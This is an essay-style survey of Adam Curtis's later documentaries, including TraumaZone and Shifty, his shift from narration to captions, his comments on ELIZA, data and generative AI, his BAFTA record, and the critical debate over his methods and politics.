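*It Felt Like a Kiss* opened at the Manchester International Festival in July 2009. Curtis made it with Punchdrunk, a theatre company whose audiences walk around inside the set, and the musician Damon Albarn. Visitors moved through an empty office building dressed as 1960s America and watched a film by Curtis about the dreams the United States sold in that decade and the power it used abroad. The title comes from "He Hit Me (And It Felt Like a Kiss)", a 1962 song by the Crystals. The film tells its history through short captions instead of narration and is set largely to pop songs.

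The Manchester commission probably gave Curtis the nerve to mix emotion with analysis, as he did two years later in *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*. He said he had lacked that nerve in 2004. In Manchester he had to frighten and seduce people standing in the room, and he could not explain things to them at length.

He returned to the festival in 2013 with the band Massive Attack, who played cover versions beneath his enormous projected images in *Everything Is Going According to Plan*. *In Conversation with Adam Curtis, Part II* (Obrist, 2012) noted that artists were increasingly interested in how Curtis breaks down the divide between art and political reporting. Curtis, however, has called avant-garde artists "boring, chilly and rather nasty people".

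He also made short films for the comedy programmes of Charlie Brooker, the creator of *Black Mirror*. Two, from 2009 and 2014, are about "Oh Dearism", Curtis's word for how disconnected bad news leaves viewers able to say only "oh dear".

### Longer films on iPlayer

| Work | Released | Form | How Curtis tells the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bitter Lake* | January 2015 | One film of over two hours | Narration, with long stretches free of it |
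| *HyperNormalisation* | October 2016 | One film of nearly three hours | Narration |
| *Can't Get You Out of My Head* | February 2021 | Six films, about eight hours | Narration |
| *Russia 1985–1999: TraumaZone* | October 2022 | Seven films of about an hour | Captions |
| *Shifty* | June 2025 | Five films of about an hour | Captions |

Working online gave Curtis more freedom as well as more length. He told the BFI that online viewers can be much more vicious than a television audience but are also more permissive, so he could let things run and become more complicated. *Bitter Lake* is about Afghanistan and the Western governments that explained the country to themselves as a fight between good and evil until they could no longer understand what was happening there. In one three-minute shot, a soldier holds a wild bird in his hand while an Afghan pop song plays. The shot is at the opposite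 extreme from the crowded 26-second passage in *The Trap*. Some viewers loathed it and others loved it, and Curtis said he could not have done it on old television.

The shot gives the viewer time with a person whom a news editor would have cut, which suits a film about stories that leave too much out. But a viewer can come away with a strong mood and only a hazy idea of the argument. Curtis worked hard on the mood, telling The Spectator that he spent about nine months thinking of the film's introduction and ten minutes making it.

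*HyperNormalisation* took its title from a term for the last years of the Soviet Union, when everyone knew the official picture of society was false and carried on as if it were true. Curtis argued that the West had reached a similar state. In *Hypernormalisation*, an interview The Register published just before the release, he called the film "a bit of a monster" and likened it to a book, with chapters that people could watch however they liked.

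Its longest strands follow Syria and Colonel Gaddafi of Libya. Curtis says that in the 1980s Western governments blamed Gaddafi for terrorism that had more to do with President Assad's Syria, because Gaddafi made a simpler villain. They later welcomed him back as a modern thinker, then dropped him when Libyans rose against him in 2011. The story supports the thesis well because the same man was treated as both villain and ally. The story is weaker as a history of terrorism, since Gaddafi's government did arm the IRA, and a Scottish court convicted a Libyan intelligence officer of the Lockerbie bombing.

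#### A novel made of real people

Curtis wanted *Can't Get You Out of My Head* to have "the form of a novel but for non-fiction", as he put it in Prospect's *How Adam Curtis gets into your head* (2021). His earlier series had used people to convey ideas, but in this one he started with the people and showed how ideas collided with what was already in their heads.

Jiang Qing was an ambitious actress in 1930s Shanghai. The studio bosses treated her with contempt, and so did Mao's fellow revolutionaries after she married him. She took revenge by helping to launch the Cultural Revolution. Michael X, a Black revolutionary in London, came out of prison to find that most of his white comrades had become hippies and no longer wanted to associate with him. The American writer Kerry Thornley wrote a hoax letter to Playboy about the Bavarian Illuminati to make fun of conspiracy theorists. The hoax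 spread, real conspiracies came to light under President Nixon, and Thornley ended up unsure what to believe.

Curtis concludes that people who try to change the world bring the old world's resentments and habits with them, and that radical movements fail when they ignore this. Two interviewers independently raised the same difficulty. BFI asked whether so many failures might make change look impossible, and Brooker, in VICE's *Charlie Brooker in Conversation with Adam Curtis*, called the series "a bracing but idiosyncratic pep talk". Curtis told both that they were projecting their own pessimism on to the films. This does not fully answer the objection, because he had deliberately picked stories that went wrong, and nobody can learn from failures alone what a success would have needed. When Brooker pressed him, he named several large projects that had worked, including the welfare state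 and mass democracy, but the series spends far less time on those.

### From voice to captions

In February 2021 Curtis was still defending his narration, but in October 2022 he released seven films in which he does not speak. He had told BFI in 2021 that he was "another character in the film", there to say what he thought. He said that directors who used no commentary claimed to be making an aesthetic choice but had really run out of anything to say.

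*TraumaZone* is about the collapse of communism in Russia and then of the democracy that followed it. Curtis made it largely from the unedited tapes that BBC crews had shot there. He had already told VICE that he loved such material. He found the finished reports doom-laden and all built the same way, whereas the raw tapes mostly recorded "stuff happening", and watching them calmed him. In *TraumaZone* factory workers, soldiers, politicians and people queuing for food go about their business for minutes at a time. Captions give the date and place and explain the politics, and there is hardly any added music.

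In the same conversation he borrowed the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between an experiencing self, immersed in events that have no meaning yet, and a narrating self that keeps a few of them and turns them into a story. Curtis said he tried to serve both. *TraumaZone* favours experience much more than anything he had made before. Its subject helps to justify this, because Russians in 1991 did not know how the story would end, and confident narration from 2022 would have kept reminding viewers that the film-maker knew.

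Between the two captioned series, Curtis created *The Way* with the actor Michael Sheen, who directed it, and the playwright James Graham, who wrote it. BBC One showed the three-part drama in February 2024. It follows a family who flee their home in the Welsh steel town of Port Talbot after unrest there grows into a national crisis.

#### *Shifty*

*Shifty* covers Britain from the start of Thatcher's government to the end of the 1990s. Curtis argues that power moved from politics to finance in those years, while a new individualism weakened the groups that might have resisted. He draws a parallel between Thatcher's trust in the logic of money and the physicist Stephen Hawking's trust in mathematics. Hawking's wife comes across as the best critic of his grander ideas. Smaller scenes matter as much, including one near the end in which the minister Peter Mandelson visits the unfinished Millennium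 Dome and telephones Tony Blair, delighted by a photograph of toad-in-the-hole.

Curtis told Burns (2025), in *Shifty*, why he had dropped the authoritative voice. He said that recent events go through a twilight period, when people still remember them in fragments and historians have not yet settled what they meant, and that he wanted to set the series in that period. In a conversation with the American director Ari Aster, published by the Guardian as *‘Nobody believes in the future any more’* (2025), he went further. He said journalists should admit that they are unsure, because audiences already know that journalists and politicians are as unsure as they are, and because "uncertainty is the realism of our time".

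The change from narration to captions is smaller than it sounds. The captions in *Shifty* still advance a thesis, and a flat statement in capital letters is hardly more tentative than a spoken one. Because Curtis still says what he thinks, his own attack on films without commentary does not apply to *Shifty*. But between captions, viewers hear people talk and have longer to notice things that do not fit the thesis.

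The other conditions of his work barely changed. He told the BFI that 98 per cent of his material comes from the BBC archive, which he can use for free, and he edits the films himself. *Shifty* cost £17,500 and still appears to be his latest film. In July 2025 he told The Spectator that his next documentary might be about America, or about a society where things look normal but are not. University of Otago's *Book to study Adam Curtis and political power* (2026) announced in November 2026 that the media scholar Brett Nicholls was writing a book on his work.

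### What he has said about computers and AI

Curtis finds computers among the hardest things to film, so he tends to approach them through people. "They govern our lives, but nothing happens," he told The Spectator, adding that he could not face another shot of a server farm.

In *HyperNormalisation* the person is Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the mid-1960s. ELIZA's best-known script imitated a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients by reflecting their words back to them. The program searched a typed sentence for keywords, swapped "my" for "your" and returned the result as a question. People confided in it even though it understood nothing.

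Curtis, who had met Weizenbaum, oversimplified when he told The Register in October 2016 that Weizenbaum thought AI was ridiculous and had invented ELIZA as a joke. Weizenbaum did call the therapist script a parody, but he wrote the program to research conversation between people and machines, and users' responses disturbed him. Those responses interested Curtis most. He said that people felt secure when they saw themselves reflected, and that social networks now offered the same comfort by finding them others like themselves. The analogy works well, although ELIZA kept no profiles of its users and could not choose whom they met. Curtis also said in the interview that "a lot of AI is an imaginative projection onto machines."

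By February 2021 Curtis was talking mostly about data. He told VICE that social media companies had presented themselves as democratisers of information while extracting information from their users "on an industrial scale". He also expected the fascination with the internet to fade quickly, and people to see quite a lot of it as "a bit of a con". In an interview with Prospect, he criticised the belief that machines with enough data will find the pattern underlying events. He argued that such systems only keep things stable and have no place for anyone to say where society should go. He compared them with the record-keeping of British officials in India, who in his view counted people partly to hide their fear of a country they did not understand.

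He gave a more personal version in a recording posted in August 2025, *Adam Curtis Interview on 'Shifty'* (2025). A lonely woman in *Shifty* uses her television to watch the security camera at the door of her block of flats, switches to the snooker, then goes back to the camera. It made her feel part of the world. Curtis said people today feel that something is watching them and taking things from them. He used the term "distraction extraction" for the process in which a constant low anxiety keeps people online, where companies can collect their data and their anger. He described it as something that had emerged, not a conspiracy.

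Curtis discussed generative AI while promoting *Shifty*, on the 18 June 2025 episode of *The Rest Is Entertainment*, a podcast with Richard Osman and Marina Hyde. AI was the last topic of the episode, although it is listed first in the title, *Adam Curtis on AI, the BBC and Bucks Fizz*. The chapter, headed "Where is generative AI taking us?", lasts under two and a half minutes.

In his clearest statement in print, from five days earlier, Curtis told Burns that he had a problem with talking about AI because nobody knows what it will be. He called it "a blank screen" for dark fears and techno-optimistic fantasies, so he sided with neither. But he was sure that AI is not neutral, because "the person who writes the first line of code is the ideologist". He was also sure that it is obsessed with the past, because it mashes up what people have already dreamed and said and plays it back to them.

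The first point improves on what he had said in 2021, because a predictive system does serve a purpose that somebody chose, even if the public had no say. The second is more accurate about the models' training material than about their output. The models learn from existing text and pictures but can do more than repeat them, just as Curtis can do more with an archive than repeat old news reports.

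Curtis has noticed the resemblance to his own work. "I sample the past and rework it," he said in the August recording, and he wondered whether he was part of the problem. *Block to the Future*, by the music critic Simon Reynolds (2025), quotes him calling the endless replaying of old music, images and films a block to the future. Curtis admitted, with a "my bad", that he had made *Shifty* the same way.

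## Awards, audiences and critics: how others have judged him

Published counts usually give Curtis four or five BAFTAs. BAFTA's own database has six.

| Year | Award | Given for | Winners named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Factual Series | *Pandora's Box* | Adam Curtis |
| 1993 | Originality | *Pandora's Box* | Adam Curtis |
| 2000 | Factual Series | *The Mayfair Set* | Adam Curtis |
| 2005 | Factual Series | *The Power of Nightmares* | Production team |
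| 2006 | Alan Clarke Award | His contribution to television | Adam Curtis |
| 2023 | Specialist Factual | *Russia 1985–1999: TraumaZone* | Adam Curtis, Sandra Gorel, Rose Garnett, Grigor Atanesian |

Five of these awards went to programmes, so a count of five is right if it leaves out the Alan Clarke Award, a personal honour that BAFTA marks "Non Competitive". Curtis received that award a year after Paul Greengrass, who had also been at Sevenoaks School. The school's *Fourth Bafta for Adam Curtis* gives too low a count because it leaves out the Originality prize and the award for *The Power of Nightmares*. The *Nightmares* award is easy to miss because the database doesn't list Curtis as a winner.

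In 1993 the BAFTA judges chose *Pandora's Box* over *Inside Story*, the BBC documentary strand for which Curtis had made "The Road to Terror". In 2005 they chose *The Power of Nightmares* over *Himalaya with Michael Palin* and *Who Do You Think You Are?*, so people in television admired the series while journalists were still arguing about it. The award doesn't settle that argument, because BAFTA juries compare programmes and don't check their sources.

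He has done less well with the long online films. *Bitter Lake* and *HyperNormalisation* were nominated for Single Documentary in 2016 and 2017, according to BAFTA, but neither won. *Shifty* is not among the 124 programmes on the full list of 2026 television and craft nominees in SHOOTonline's *“Adolescence” Leads TV Nominations Tally For The 2026 BAFTA Awards* (2026). More surprisingly, given how well known he is for his editing, no Curtis film appears among the nominees for factual editing, which BAFTA lists back to the mid-1990s.

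*The Century of the Self* won the Broadcast Award for best documentary series and the Longman-History Today award for historical film of the year, but not a BAFTA. Festivals in San Francisco (2005), Sheffield (2009) and Columbia, Missouri (True/False, 2015) have honoured his work as a whole.

### How many people watch

Curtis has put the audience for *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace* at 1.6 million, though this is not an official rating. If it is right, many people tuned in to a difficult BBC Two documentary, but it doesn't measure how many followed the argument or believed it. No comparable figure has surfaced for the iPlayer films, so nobody outside the BBC can tell whether he gained or lost viewers by leaving the broadcast schedule.

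Unofficial copies of Curtis's films reach an audience that nobody has counted. iPlayer is for viewers in the United Kingdom, but when *Can't Get You Out of My Head* came out in 2021, The New York Review of Books, in *The Paranoid Style in Adam Curtis*, told readers elsewhere that they could find it on a website that calls itself a non-profit library. A student reading list at an arts university, GCD Community Resources List's *HyperNormalisation, Adam Curtis, 2016*, links to a copy on YouTube. The New York Review of Books also noticed a steady stream of commenters on Reddit and YouTube who were astonished by Curtis's work. This is good evidence that the films reach viewers well beyond Britain and that some are devoted to them, but poor evidence of numbers, because people who stop watching early rarely leave a comment.

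### The case for Curtis

The novelist Jonathan Lethem profiled Curtis for the New York Times Magazine in 2016 under the headline "Adam Curtis and the Secret History of Everything". In January 2021 Sam Knight of The New Yorker called the films "hallucinatory, daring attempts to explain modern mass predicaments". Both phrases point to the scale of what Curtis attempts, which is to explain why people in several countries came to feel as they do. Most television history covers a single war or reign. He has also watched enough of the BBC archive to find faces and incidents that nobody else has used.

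Curtis's ability to turn an abstraction into a story is clearest in the sequence of *Can't Get You Out of My Head* about Afeni Shakur, the mother of the rapper Tupac Shakur. The Nation, one of his tougher critics, admired it in *Adam Curtis's Modern Discontents*. In April 1969 the police arrested Shakur and 20 other members of the Black Panthers and accused them of conspiring to bomb police stations and other public places. She faced up to 300 years in prison. She was pregnant during the trial and chose to defend herself. Cross-examining Ralph White, an undercover policeman, she got him to admit that he and two other agents had been behind many of the provocations in the case. He also admitted that he had found the Panthers' work beautiful and felt he had betrayed the community. The jury acquitted all the defendants.

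Few people would remember a lecture that made the same general point about state infiltration of radical movements. Here the story is also evidence, because White's testimony bears directly on what the police did. Even The New York Review of Books, which disliked nearly everything else in the series, found the passage on how the Ku Klux Klan invented its own history swift and accurate.

### Theory as fact

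Andrew Anthony, who profiled Curtis for the Observer in January 2015, raised the complaint that Curtis presents theory as fact. The New York Review of Books gave examples from *Can't Get You Out of My Head*. One concerns Robin Douglas-Home, an aristocrat and jazz pianist who suffered from depression and killed himself a few years after a very public divorce. Curtis says in the narration that men like Douglas-Home had grown up expecting power, and that as it faded they felt "a terrible melancholy, that in some would turn to despair". The review asked how Curtis could know what Douglas-Home was thinking, and called mind-reading a cardinal sin in journalism.

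Another example is Curtis's account of the painkiller OxyContin. He says that laid-off American workers told doctors they were injured in order to get higher disability benefits, and the doctors prescribed the drug. The review objected that he had no support for this and left out the admitted guilt of Purdue Pharma, the company that marketed the drug. That omission shifts the blame from the seller to the patients. Curtis had better support for connecting the crisis with the loss of industrial work. The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton have argued for a similar link at length, but that doesn't show that workers lied.

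The review was careless in places too. It said the people whose heads Curtis claims to enter are all dead, although its own list of his characters includes the singer Joan Baez, who was alive. It also mocked him for saying that nobody knew what the tranquilliser Valium touched inside people, claiming that the drug's makers understood perfectly well what it did and how. But scientists did not identify the receptors Valium acts on until 1977, 14 years after it went on sale.

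Curtis's general defence, which he gave to Darke, is that viewers can take the story and leave the interpretation. This works for the large claims at the start and end of a film, which anyone can recognise as opinion, but not for Douglas-Home, where the interpretation is part of the story and Curtis delivers it in the same even voice as the dates. The critic John Bleasdale, in *Adam Curtis’s conspiracy cinematic universe*, complained that Curtis "won't let us check his bibliography". That is unfair in the case of *The Power of Nightmares*, for which Curtis published a reading list, but a reading list could not support his guess about the late Douglas-Home's feelings.

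### Leaps from one thing to another

Other critics accept many of the facts but doubt the connections between them. When guards removed Jiang Qing from the courtroom at her trial, she shouted that it was right to rebel. Curtis quotes this and then says that the force she had prophesied, individualism, re-emerged in China. The New York Review of Books pointed out that she makes no such prophecy in the series. The artist Tiffany Sia reminded the reviewer that Jiang had also called herself Chairman Mao's dog, who bit whomever he asked her to bite, a description that fits poorly with individualism.

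The Nation objected more broadly to the same story, arguing that Curtis makes Jiang's old resentments a driving force of the Cultural Revolution and leaves out the policy disputes inside the Communist Party and the material conditions of the time. The magazine found the same habit in his earlier series, which credit Edward Bernays with doing much to turn Americans into consumers and a few neoconservatives with uniting the country through fear. Max Steuer attacked *The Trap* on similar grounds, saying that Curtis overrated the power of academics.

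Curtis replies that all journalists make leaps. He also has a reason for starting with people and ideas. He told Obrist that he was inspired by the sociologist Max Weber, who he thought challenged the crude Marxism that explains everything by economic forces. If ideas and feelings do change history, The Nation's demand for material conditions partly assumes what it needs to prove.

But journalists can usually check their claims about causes. A reporter who writes that a bank collapsed because its customers panicked can look up the withdrawals. It is hard to imagine a record showing that Jiang's anger at Shanghai film bosses mattered more than Mao's struggle with his rivals. Weber dealt with such problems by comparing societies that held a belief with others that did not, to see whether the belief made a difference. Curtis draws many parallels but seldom looks for cases that would count against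 his argument.

### The spell of the style

The Nation wrote that Curtis's manner is spellbinding, but that his alternative histories, though beautiful, end up resembling propaganda. Dennis Broe, reviewing *Shifty* for the website Culture Matters, thought the rapid cutting "simply overwhelms thinking". The New York Review of Books said that laying clips end to end makes a montage, not an essay, and that Curtis piles up assertions instead of making arguments.

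These critics disagree about what is wrong with the films. Broe blamed the editing, while the reviewer for the New York Review of Books blamed the commentary and might have liked the films as a "fever dream collage". *TraumaZone* largely answers both complaints, since it has no narrator and lets shots run for minutes. The objection is strongest against passages like the 26 seconds of *The Trap*, where a viewer has no time to disagree.

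In 2021 Curtis gave the cheeky answer that most political journalists could not understand his films because they were not interested in music, according to *The vicious genius of Adam Curtis* (The Spectator Australia, 2025). He has also insisted that he is a journalist and not an artist, and the BFI reported that he loathes being called a film-maker. These two positions don't fit together well. If music carries part of the meaning, critics who judge the films by their transcripts are missing something. But a journalist's claims ought to hold up in a transcript, and by calling himself a journalist Curtis invites the standard that The New York Review of Books applied to him.

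A second BFI article, the review *Can’t Get You out of My Head gets lost in its own thoughts*, was milder. It found that the series prompts viewers to do more research but lacks rigour itself. That seems a fair description of how many people use his work.

### Why his politics are hard to label

Curtis has described his politics differently in different interviews. In the interview with Darke, which Film Comment published in July 2012, he said that it was "complete rubbish" to call him a lefty, that he didn't really have any politics, and that he had a libertarian tendency. In February 2021 he told the podcast *Red Scare* that he was a progressive, with an emotional sympathy for radicalism and a suspicion of anyone whose politics were consistent. In December 2022 he told Aris Roussinos of UnHerd that people could read *The Century of the Self* as "a crystal perfect piece of neoconservative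 ideology". He had presented that reading to Darke as his own argument, but he told Roussinos that it was not what he actually thought and that he didn't really know what his politics were.

Critics disagree about Curtis's politics partly because his films combine ideas from different political camps. Like many conservatives and socialists, he thinks individualism dissolves the bonds between people. Like libertarians, he distrusts experts who manage people from above, but he also wants change on a scale that usually only radicals ask for. A viewer who notices only one of these themes can see him as an ally. In 2021 Miles Ellingham wrote in Jacobin, an American socialist magazine, that Curtis offered "revolutionary Marxist critiques of capitalist instability". Bleasdale thought that *Shifty* claims to be neither left nor right but "always ends up being right". The New York Review of Books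 saw no politics in the films at all, because he never makes a consistent choice.

Curtis is even vaguer about what he wants. The Nation observed that he says little about health care or the vote, and that ordinary people in his films rarely resist anything. He describes the American left as retreating into art and music, and leaves out the civil rights organisers of the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition, though he did praise Black Lives Matter in interviews about the 2021 series. After *HyperNormalisation* he asked liberals, on the podcast *Chapo Trap House*, whether they really wanted change or only wanted the banks "to be a little bit nicer". *Can't Get You Out of My Head* ends with three possible futures, and he prefers one that is new but that he doesn't describe. The Nation accepted that he has no duty to supply a programme. Still, it is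 reasonable to note his lack of new ideas, because he has spent years scolding think tanks and the left for the same thing.

### His standing in 2025 and 2026

*Shifty* received enthusiastic reviews from papers with differing politics. Lucy Mangan's Guardian review called it "stylish, intelligent TV with something to say", and the headline on Hadley Freeman's piece in The Times ended "I loved it". On the left, Jacobin's *In Shifty, Adam Curtis Charts the UK’s Unraveling* (2025) found the style familiar but as powerful and haunting as ever. Several critics were both irritated and impressed. The Telegraph's headline used the words "thrilling, maddening and soul-destroying", and Bleasdale compared Curtis to the pseudo-archaeologist Graham Hancock but still thought the series excellent, calling it "beguiling and maddening". The Nation had also used the word "maddening" in 2021. Few reviewers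 now expect Curtis to change his method, and most seem to have decided some time ago whether they can tolerate it.

Universities have begun to teach and study him. In a seminar for a history module at the University of Warwick, students discuss what Curtis argues in *Shifty* and what he means by the atomisation of British society. On 3 November 2026, the University of Otago in New Zealand announced a planned book by Brett Nicholls on Curtis and political power, calling Curtis one of the most distinctive and influential documentary film-makers of the modern era. Earlier research at Otago treated him as a polemicist who builds accounts of the political present out of borrowed images and challenges the competence of political elites.
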